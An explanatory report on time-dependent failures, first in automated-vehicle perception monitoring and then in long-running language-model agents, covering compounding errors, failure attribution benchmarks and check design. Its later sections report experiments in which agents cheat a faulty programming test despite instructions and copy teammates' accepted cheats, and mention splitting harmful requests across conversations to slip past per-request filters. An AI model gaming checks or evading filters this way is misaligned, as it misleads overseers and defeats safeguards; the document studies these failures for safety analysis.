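Fainekos and colleagues checked a detector against a requirement that spans several frames, using a KITTI recording of a cyclist. Any object labelled "cyclist" with a probability above 0.7 had to keep that label, with a probability above 0.6, for the next five frames. The detector failed because it reported a pedestrian in the cyclist's place in frames 84 and 85. When they relaxed the requirement to accept a pedestrian close to the cyclist's last position, the same recording passed. The relaxed version is suitable only if path prediction can tolerate a change of label, which Uber's software in 2018 could not.

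*Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) extends the logic to cover positions and overlaps in space. One of its requirements is that every new object gets a label within one second and keeps that label until the object disappears. Checking this needs no labelled data because it only compares the system's outputs with each other. The researchers also checked the human-made labels in public driving datasets as if they were a system's output, and found inconsistencies.

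Like most stability metrics, this requirement misses constant errors. Uber's software would have met it if it had classified Herzberg as a vehicle throughout. The 40-metre requirement would catch a failure to report a pedestrian at all, but a team can check it only with labelled recordings or another source of information about who is there.

These checks ran on recordings, whereas *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) presents a monitor that works while the system is running. One of its requirements is that an object detected away from the edges of the image with a confidence above 0.8 also appeared in the previous frame with a confidence above 0.7. In simulated street scenes, checking this took 0.014 milliseconds per frame with five objects and about 0.5 milliseconds with an average of ten, which is still negligible at ten frames a second. Computing time grows exponentially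 with the number of objects that a requirement compares with one another, so complicated requirements could become too slow to check.

Balakrishnan and colleagues reported computing times but not how many failures the monitor found or how often it raised a false alarm. This requirement would cause a false alarm whenever a pedestrian stepped out from behind a van in the middle of the image. A live monitor also can't confirm that a pedestrian has been missing for 0.5 seconds until the 0.5 seconds are over. If the car is supposed to slow down in response, the monitor needs a shorter limit than the test uses.

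Later monitors use the network's internal signals. As Yatbaz and colleagues point out, a missed object is a silent failure, because the planner receives no sign that anything is missing. Their lidar monitor recognised such failures better with several frames than an otherwise matched monitor did with one. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check timed requirements directly on a network's internal representation of what the sensors show. This avoids a separate learned program that turns images into named objects and can itself be wrong. The results agreed closely with what had happened, but the tests involved robots handling objects, not traffic.

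Time limits also appear in requirements from industry. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm, 2026) gives example requirements for software that checks whether a car is on a road where the driver may let go of the steering wheel. If a sensor delivers no valid data for more than 200 milliseconds, the software must give more weight to the other sensors. If its combined confidence then stays below 0.75 for more than 100 milliseconds, the car must reduce its maximum speed and alert the driver.

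A third requirement covers a slow error that separate checks might miss. If the estimated position drifts by more than 3 metres in 30 seconds, the car must alert the driver and slow to 10 km/h or less. Abbaspour and colleagues present these numbers as a proof of concept and do not derive them from the car's speed or braking. Slowing that much on a motorway could cause a rear-end collision, so this requirement would need a closed-loop test too.

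### From a crash limit to a pattern of misses

A limit for one situation should also fit the risk that is acceptable for the whole vehicle. The safety-case template in *The missing link* connects the two. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. The template starts with a limit on crashes caused by perception errors and divides it among dangerous situations. For each situation,

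crash rate = rate of the situation × share of cases with the error pattern × share of those that end in a crash

In the earlier stopped-car example, the researchers estimated that at most about 1 in 10,000 approaches contains the pattern of 14 or more misses. To turn this into a crash rate, they assumed that the situation occurs at every intersection, or once every 500 metres. To be cautious, they also assumed that the pattern always causes a crash. At 40 km/h, the car meets the situation 80 times an hour. The result is 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per frame, which at ten frames a second allows one crash every 126 hours.

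A team can also work in the other direction, from an acceptable crash rate to a limit on the detector. Here is an illustration with the same car:

1. The team accepts one crash of this kind in 100,000 hours.
2. The car makes 80 approaches an hour, or 8 million in that time, so at most 1 in 8 million may contain the pattern.
3. If misses are independent, a detector that misses 4.6 percent of frames meets this limit.
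4. If misses come in runs that last five frames on average, the same miss rate produces the pattern in more than 2 of 100 approaches.

The team therefore has to set the limit on how often the pattern occurs, not on the miss rate. But to show by test drives alone that the pattern is rare enough, the team would have to drive about 24 million approaches, or 300,000 hours, without the pattern occurring once.

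The template also needs an estimate for dangerous situations that nobody listed. *The missing link* suggests using a US list of pre-crash situations that covers 99.4 percent of reported crashes of cars and other light vehicles, and treating the remaining 0.6 percent as the unlisted share. This assumes that automated cars crash in the same situations as human drivers, which is doubtful for failures such as braking hard for an object that isn't there.

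Analysts can easily slip back to judging single frames even with this template. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* adopts the stopped-car example, including its 14 misses, for a monitor of another detector, but counts each individual miss of a car in the relevant area as hazardous. This is cautious, but it treats a miss that the tracker would bridge the same as one that leads to a crash.

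### What the added rows cost

The number of rows grows quickly, since ten guide words, five types of object, four distances, three speeds and three durations give 1,800 combinations. Molloy and McDermid warn of a "combinatorial explosion" even without durations. They suggest analysing the system at a suitably high level and noting when a guide word only repeats an earlier result. A team can also work backward from dangerous behaviour such as interrupted braking, as in MoSAFE, and add rows only for the patterns that produce it.

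Every limit also depends on the car's speed. The next table applies the 0.5-second limit to a pedestrian standing in the lane. It assumes the car keeps its speed during the gap and then immediately brakes at 7 m/s².

| Speed | Closest distance at which a 0.5 s gap can begin and the car still stops in time |
|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 9 m |
| 50 km/h | 21 m |
| 70 km/h | 37 m |
| 90 km/h | 57 m |

At 50 km/h, the 40-metre requirement doesn't protect a pedestrian the system stops detecting at 15 metres, unless the car has already slowed. At 90 km/h, a car can meet the requirement and still fail to stop after any half-second gap that begins within 40 metres. The team therefore has to record the speed range next to the limit and add a row for faster roads.

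A software update can invalidate a limit. If a team retrains the detector in the stopped-car example, it only has to measure the detector's miss rates again, and it can reuse the test data and the rest of the argument. *The missing link* presents this limited rework as an advantage of the template.

A change to the tracker is more serious because it alters the pattern itself. Suppose a team wants fewer outdated objects and sets the tracker to drop an object after five missed frames instead of nine. The number of misses needed to create the danger falls from 14 to 10. If misses are independent and occur at a rate of 6.7 percent, the paper's upper estimate for ordinary scenes, the share of approaches with the pattern rises from about 1 in 87,000 to 1 in 300. Because the detector hasn't changed, nothing in its row of the failure table would give the team a reason to review it.

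Manufacturers can now install such changes remotely, so a car's behaviour may change overnight. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI safety in road vehicles, requires a new approval for any modified AI system before it returns to operation. In the tracker example, this requirement would help only if the approval also covered the tracker, which may contain no AI. Each row should therefore list the versions of the tracker, planner and brake software for which its limit holds, and the team should repeat the closed-loop test whenever any of them changes.

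### Where an ordinary row is enough

Many failures don't require any of this work. In *An STPA Primer* (2013), Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, explains that methods such as FMEA date from a time when engineers could separate a system's parts and analyse them independently. Parts of an automated car can still be analysed this way. A cracked lens, a loose connector or a camera without power has much the same effect whatever happened in the previous second, and the fault usually lasts until someone repairs it. An ordinary failure table row with a severity, a cause and a control describes such a fault well.

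The ordinary row is enough if a wrong output would have the same effect regardless of what happened in earlier frames. If the effect depends on what the tracker, planner or vehicle has retained from those frames, the row needs a pattern and a limit.

FMEA is also worth keeping alongside the newer methods. The safety-case template depends on the claim that the listed pattern covers every dangerous sequence of errors in its situation, and *The missing link* names FMEA as one way to support that claim. In the comparison by Sulaman and colleagues, eight of the hazards appeared only in the FMEA, although the *STPA Primer* states that STPA finds every cause that other methods find, and more.

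## Do language-model agents fail step by step or over whole runs?

A language-model agent works on a task by choosing one action at a time, such as running a command or opening a web page. Software carries out the action and adds the result to the context, the text the model receives before choosing the next action. The agent's outputs therefore become part of its later inputs, so one mistake can lead to more, as a planner's errors compound in closed-loop driving.

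In step-level analysis, an evaluator judges each action on its own, given the information the agent had at the time. In trajectory-level analysis, the evaluator judges the whole run by its outcome and by how the steps fit together. The two verdicts can differ. Suppose an agent asked to free up disk space moves the old backups to a temporary folder, then empties that folder forty steps later. Each action is routine on its own, but together they destroy the backups.

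The comparison between agents and perception systems has limits. A car keeps moving while its detector misses a pedestrian, but most agent tasks can wait while the agent checks its work, and many of its actions can be undone. An agent's steps also differ from each other more than camera frames do, since one step may open a file and the next may send a payment. A tracker drops a lost object within seconds, while a wrong statement can stay in an agent's context until the run ends.

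### From one step to a hundred

An agent that succeeds at each step with probability p completes an n-step run with probability pⁿ, if errors are independent and any error ruins the run. At 99 percent per step, it completes about 37 percent of 100-step runs (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solved this formula for the number of steps at which the success rate falls to s, which is ln s / ln p. At 99 percent per step, an agent has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and at 99.9 percent, 693. This gain of 0.9 percentage points per step makes the run about ten times as long.

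Recovery has a similar effect. In this illustration, the agent still makes an error in 1 percent of steps but repairs some of these errors before they do damage.

| Share of errors repaired | Runs of 100 steps that succeed |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Half | 61% |
| Nine in ten | 90% |

Dependence between errors can raise or lower the share of runs that succeed. Suppose one task in ten is so hard that the agent fails 10 percent of its steps, and it never fails a step in the others. The average success rate is still 99 percent per step, but 90 percent of runs succeed because the errors are concentrated in a few runs.

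Suppose a run can still succeed with up to three errors. If errors are independent and the error rate is 1 percent per step, 98 percent of runs succeed. If the first error raises the rate to 5 percent for the rest of the run, 67 percent succeed. A developer who knows only the average success rate per step can't tell which case applies, just as a detector's miss rate doesn't show how long its gaps in detection last.

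### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model's own mistakes make it less accurate. They gave models a list of words with a number for each. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

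The researchers also scored each addition separately, counting it as correct if the model added the right number, even if the total was already wrong. This score fell as the run went on. To find out why, they replaced the model's earlier answers with answers containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after an error-free history but were still less accurate after a faulty one.

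Qwen3 models that reason in writing before they answer did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Removing the earlier answers from the context also helped, while telling a model to check its work did not fully solve the problem. The task is artificial, but Sinha and colleagues found that earlier errors had the same effect in more realistic tests, including one where an agent shops on a website.

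A single wrong value can persist even if the model handles every later step correctly. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-8B, number a list of records one by one, and around step 100 raised the number in the model's own previous answer by 10. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. Someone who checked only whether each number was one higher than the last would have found only the jump. When software put the correct count before every message, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps.

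The model in that experiment was small and did not reason before answering, so the result may not apply to the strongest current models. Those models still have trouble with long chains of steps in some tasks. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write programs for 3D scenes in which one event has to cause the next. GPT-6 Astra's score on 13-step sequences was roughly a fifth of its score on short ones. Its score fell much less when it worked through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so the software around a model can also matter.

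Serval's reminder worked because it came from outside the model. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, also found that models don't reliably correct their own reasoning and sometimes make it worse, but do better when they can compare several candidate answers or use another outside check.

### Does the risk of failure change during a task?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents have a constant hazard, meaning that an agent's chance of failing in the next minute doesn't depend on how far it has come. Minutes are measured by how long a person would need for the same work. Ord used data from METR, a research organisation that measures how long tasks take people and how often agents complete them. METR's 170 tasks came mainly from software engineering and related fields.

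If the hazard is constant, each agent has a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks should complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. The tasks it completes 80 percent of the time should be 0.32 times as long as those it completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, METR had estimated these lengths at 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to 0.32, given the noise. He suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks that all have to succeed, and that the agents of the time were bad at recovering from mistakes.

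Ord withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he describes a new analysis that fitted curves with an extra parameter, k, to METR's data. A k of 1 means a constant hazard, and a lower k means the hazard falls during the task. The estimates clustered around 0.6 for AI models, compared with 0.37 for people.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that such curves can't support this conclusion, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on half of the tasks of each length and 100 minutes on the other half. It completes 72 percent of 10-minute tasks and 25 percent of 100-minute tasks. A constant hazard fitted to the 10-minute tasks would predict only 4 percent for the 100-minute tasks. The hazard therefore appears to fall, although it is constant within each task.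 Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. If the hazard is constant within each task, two runs of a 30-minute task should both succeed about as often as one run of a 60-minute task. If the hazard rises during a task, they should both succeed about as often as one run of a task shorter than 60 minutes. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the median estimate of this matching task length is about 39 minutes.

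Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. For those five models, the estimates pointed to a rising hazard. In METR's newer data, nine of ten strong models also showed a rising hazard in the main analysis, but none did when he used only tasks with measured rather than estimated human times. The method also assumes that runs are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks doesn't change with length.

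Estimates could show a rising hazard because errors lead to more errors, or because task difficulty grows faster than the time people need to complete the tasks. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to test agents on the same task at several lengths.

### Which step caused the failure?

When a run fails, a developer wants to find where it went wrong, a task researchers call failure attribution. The answer depends on what counts as the cause. Suppose an agent has to add up a company's spending for March.

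| Step | What happens | Role in the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The agent opens the February file, notices and switches to March | First wrong step, but harmless |
| 9 | It converts euros to dollars at an outdated rate | Decisive step |
| 10–29 | It adds up the converted amounts without mistakes | Correct steps that carry the error along |
| 30 | It reports a total that doesn't match the accounts | Visible failure |

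A developer who looks only at step 30 might try to improve the agent's arithmetic, which was sound.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would turn a failed run into a success. If there are several, the earliest counts. Taken literally, the definition would also include step 4, because it assumes that the agent acts correctly after the correction. In practice, annotators had to judge which mistakes were serious enough to cause the failure.

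The Who&When dataset contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. They were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their own labels and discussed those until they agreed.

The researchers then had language models read the logs and name the cause. The best method for finding the responsible agent was right in 53.5 percent of cases, but the best method for finding the exact step was right in only 14.2 percent. On the shorter runs, a model that read the whole log at once found the step less often than random guessing would, which is 19 percent of the time.

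Newer models are much better at this. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic on part of the same dataset. The table shows how often each model named the exact step.

| Model | Shorter runs (9 steps on average) | Longer runs (29 steps on average) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52% | 36% |
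| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43% | 29% |

In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 named the decisive step in 45 to 50 percent of 126 shorter runs. The percentages for the longer runs imply a test set of only 28, so Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 5 on those amounts to one run. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that in longer software tasks, GPT-5.5 found the exact step in 21.9 percent of failed runs. In 48.7 percent, it came within three steps, which is often close enough for a developer who will read the log anyway.

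Two other datasets from 2025 classify the errors. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) contains 148 long records of agent runs, with errors labeled by people. The best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11 percent at finding and classifying them. The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) sorts failures into 14 modes. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), experts studied 150 tasks in five systems for its first version. The dataset later grew to more than 1,600 runs, with labels from both people and models.

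MAST groups its failure modes into three categories. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives their shares as 42 percent for problems in the specification, 37 percent for poor coordination between agents and 21 percent for inadequate checking of the result. Poor coordination is the hardest to see in a single step, because it includes one agent ignoring what another has reported.

To get more certain labels, *Who&When Pro* (2026) inserted one error into each of a set of successful runs and kept the 12,326 that then failed, according to *ReCast* (2026). The inserted error therefore caused the failure, but inserted errors can be easier to recognise than natural ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that simple programs that never compare steps could match or beat GPT-4.1 on this and two similar datasets, so a high score doesn't prove that a model has followed an error through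 the run.

### Loops and drift

An agent can also fail without a decisive step. Retrying a failed download is reasonable, but retrying it 200 times is a failure, even though no single attempt is much worse than the others. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives repeating earlier steps without progress the largest share of MAST's failure modes, at 15.7 percent. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* mentions a catalogue of 63 incidents with agents in commercial use that includes runaway loops and endless retries.

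An agent usually has a record of its failed attempts in its context, unlike the car that keeps returning to a blocked exit. The record may even prolong the loop if the model continues the pattern in its own history, as Qwen3-8B did with the wrong count. A simple remedy is to stop the agent after a set number of identical actions with identical results. The limit has to allow for legitimate repetition, such as checking every minute whether a long computation has finished.

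An agent can also drift slowly over a long task, because it may have to shorten its notes repeatedly to fit them into the context. If each new version has a 98 percent chance of keeping a given requirement, the requirement survives 20 versions in only about 67 percent of runs, even though every summary looks adequate beside the one before it. In Vending-Bench (2025), an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business over a long period, so an order it forgets can cost money many steps later.

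People can exploit the same weakness. Someone who wants help with something harmful can split it into requests that each look ordinary and spread them over several conversations. A filter that checks each request separately will let them all through.

### When one agent's output becomes another's input

In a team of agents, a failure can also spread from one run to the next. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

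In the basic experiment, 7 percent of agents working alone cheated. Agents in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' earlier solutions, each marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

These figures come from one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and depend on the instructions. When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated without seeing another agent cheat. The results also varied by model. One accepted cheat raised GPT-5.6 Terra's cheating rate from 17 to 58 percent, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

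Rejecting the cheats helped only to a limited extent. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents that saw them in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that these agents took the record as permission to cheat and also learned from it how to do so, since the cheat was the only code that passed.

The effect lasted mainly within one conversation. On a new problem with an empty record, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 percent. Clearing the context also removed most of the influence in the experiments on running totals.

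Vaid also connected 256 agents in networks where each saw the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Warnings from honest agents reduced the share of cheaters after three rounds from 30 to 12 percent. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

Vaid's experiments show that testing each agent alone can miss a serious problem. The automatic test made the problem worse by marking a forbidden solution as accepted where the whole team could see it. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they don't show how often one would arise in ordinary use.

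### What each kind of check catches and costs

| | Checking each step | Checking the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Catches | A forbidden or clearly wrong action, before it takes effect | Missed goals, loops, drift and harmful combinations |
| Misses | Harm that arises only from several steps together | Errors that leave the final result looking right |
| Main cost | Many judgements and false alarms | Damage may already have happened |

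False alarms add up over a run, as errors do. If a step check wrongly stops the agent in 1 percent of correct steps, it interrupts 63 percent of flawless 100-step runs.

Reading a log step by step also takes more computation than reading it once. Zhang and colleagues measured this for the longer runs in Who&When by counting tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes.

| Method | Tokens per run | Right agent | Right step |
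|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 17,106 | 57% | 4% |
| Step by step | 87,720 | 36% | 8% |
| Whole log for the agent, then that agent's steps | 149,177 | 57% | 12% |

The combined method was the most accurate because it used the whole log to choose the agent and then had fewer steps to examine, but it cost almost nine times as much as a single reading.

A monitor that follows a run as it unfolds could in principle stop a failing agent early. In *CatchBench*, one such monitor scored 0.74 (0.5 is chance) when predicting failure from the first quarter of each coding run. But failed runs in this dataset tended to be shorter, and a predictor that used only run size scored 0.79. On a second dataset, in which agents served simulated customers, no monitor reached 0.70 even with the complete record.

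Checking at intervals is a compromise between checking every step and checking only the finished task. Suppose a reliable outside check, such as a set of software tests, runs every 20 steps, and the agent redoes those steps if the check fails. If each step succeeds 99 percent of the time, a block of 20 succeeds 82 percent of the time, so the agent needs about 122 steps on average to finish a 100-step task. Without the intermediate checks, it would have to repeat the whole task after a failure and would need about 273 steps on average. Redoing a block works only if the agent can undo the failed steps, so a payment or a deletion still needs a check beforehand.

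### Failure tables for agents

MAST and similar lists already supply part of an FMEA, because they name failure modes and in some cases give their frequency. Who&When Pro, for example, distinguishes 18 kinds of error in areas such as planning, action and verification. An analyst still has to add the effects, severity and controls for a particular agent, since repeating a step might waste a second in one agent and charge a customer twice in another.

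The table below adapts the time-aware rows from the previous section to agents. Its entries are illustrative, and the tests in the first and last columns follow Serval and Vaid's experiments.

| Worksheet column | Wrong value carried along | Endless retry | Copied violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure mode | Agent keeps calculating from a wrong total | Agent repeats an action that can't succeed | Agent copies a teammate's forbidden shortcut |
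| Memory involved | Its own earlier answers | Earlier attempts, but no count of them | The team's shared record |
| Situation | No outside record of the total | Each attempt costs money or changes data | An automatic test accepts the shortcut |
| Limit | Compare with the source every 20 steps | Three identical attempts with the same result | No shared result before an independent review |
| Closed-loop test | Insert a wrong total and count the steps until the agent corrects it | Make the tool fail permanently | Plant one violation and count the copies |

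STPA's questions about timing and order also apply. In the disk-space example, emptying the temporary folder is safe before the backups arrive there and unsafe afterwards. Considering whether the deletion is too early, too late or out of sequence gives an analyst a reason to check what the folder contains at that moment. An analyst who considers only whether deleting is right or wrong would miss the difference.

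The limits hold only for the version the team tested, as with a car's software. After seeing one accepted cheat, GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in 96 percent of cases, while Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated.
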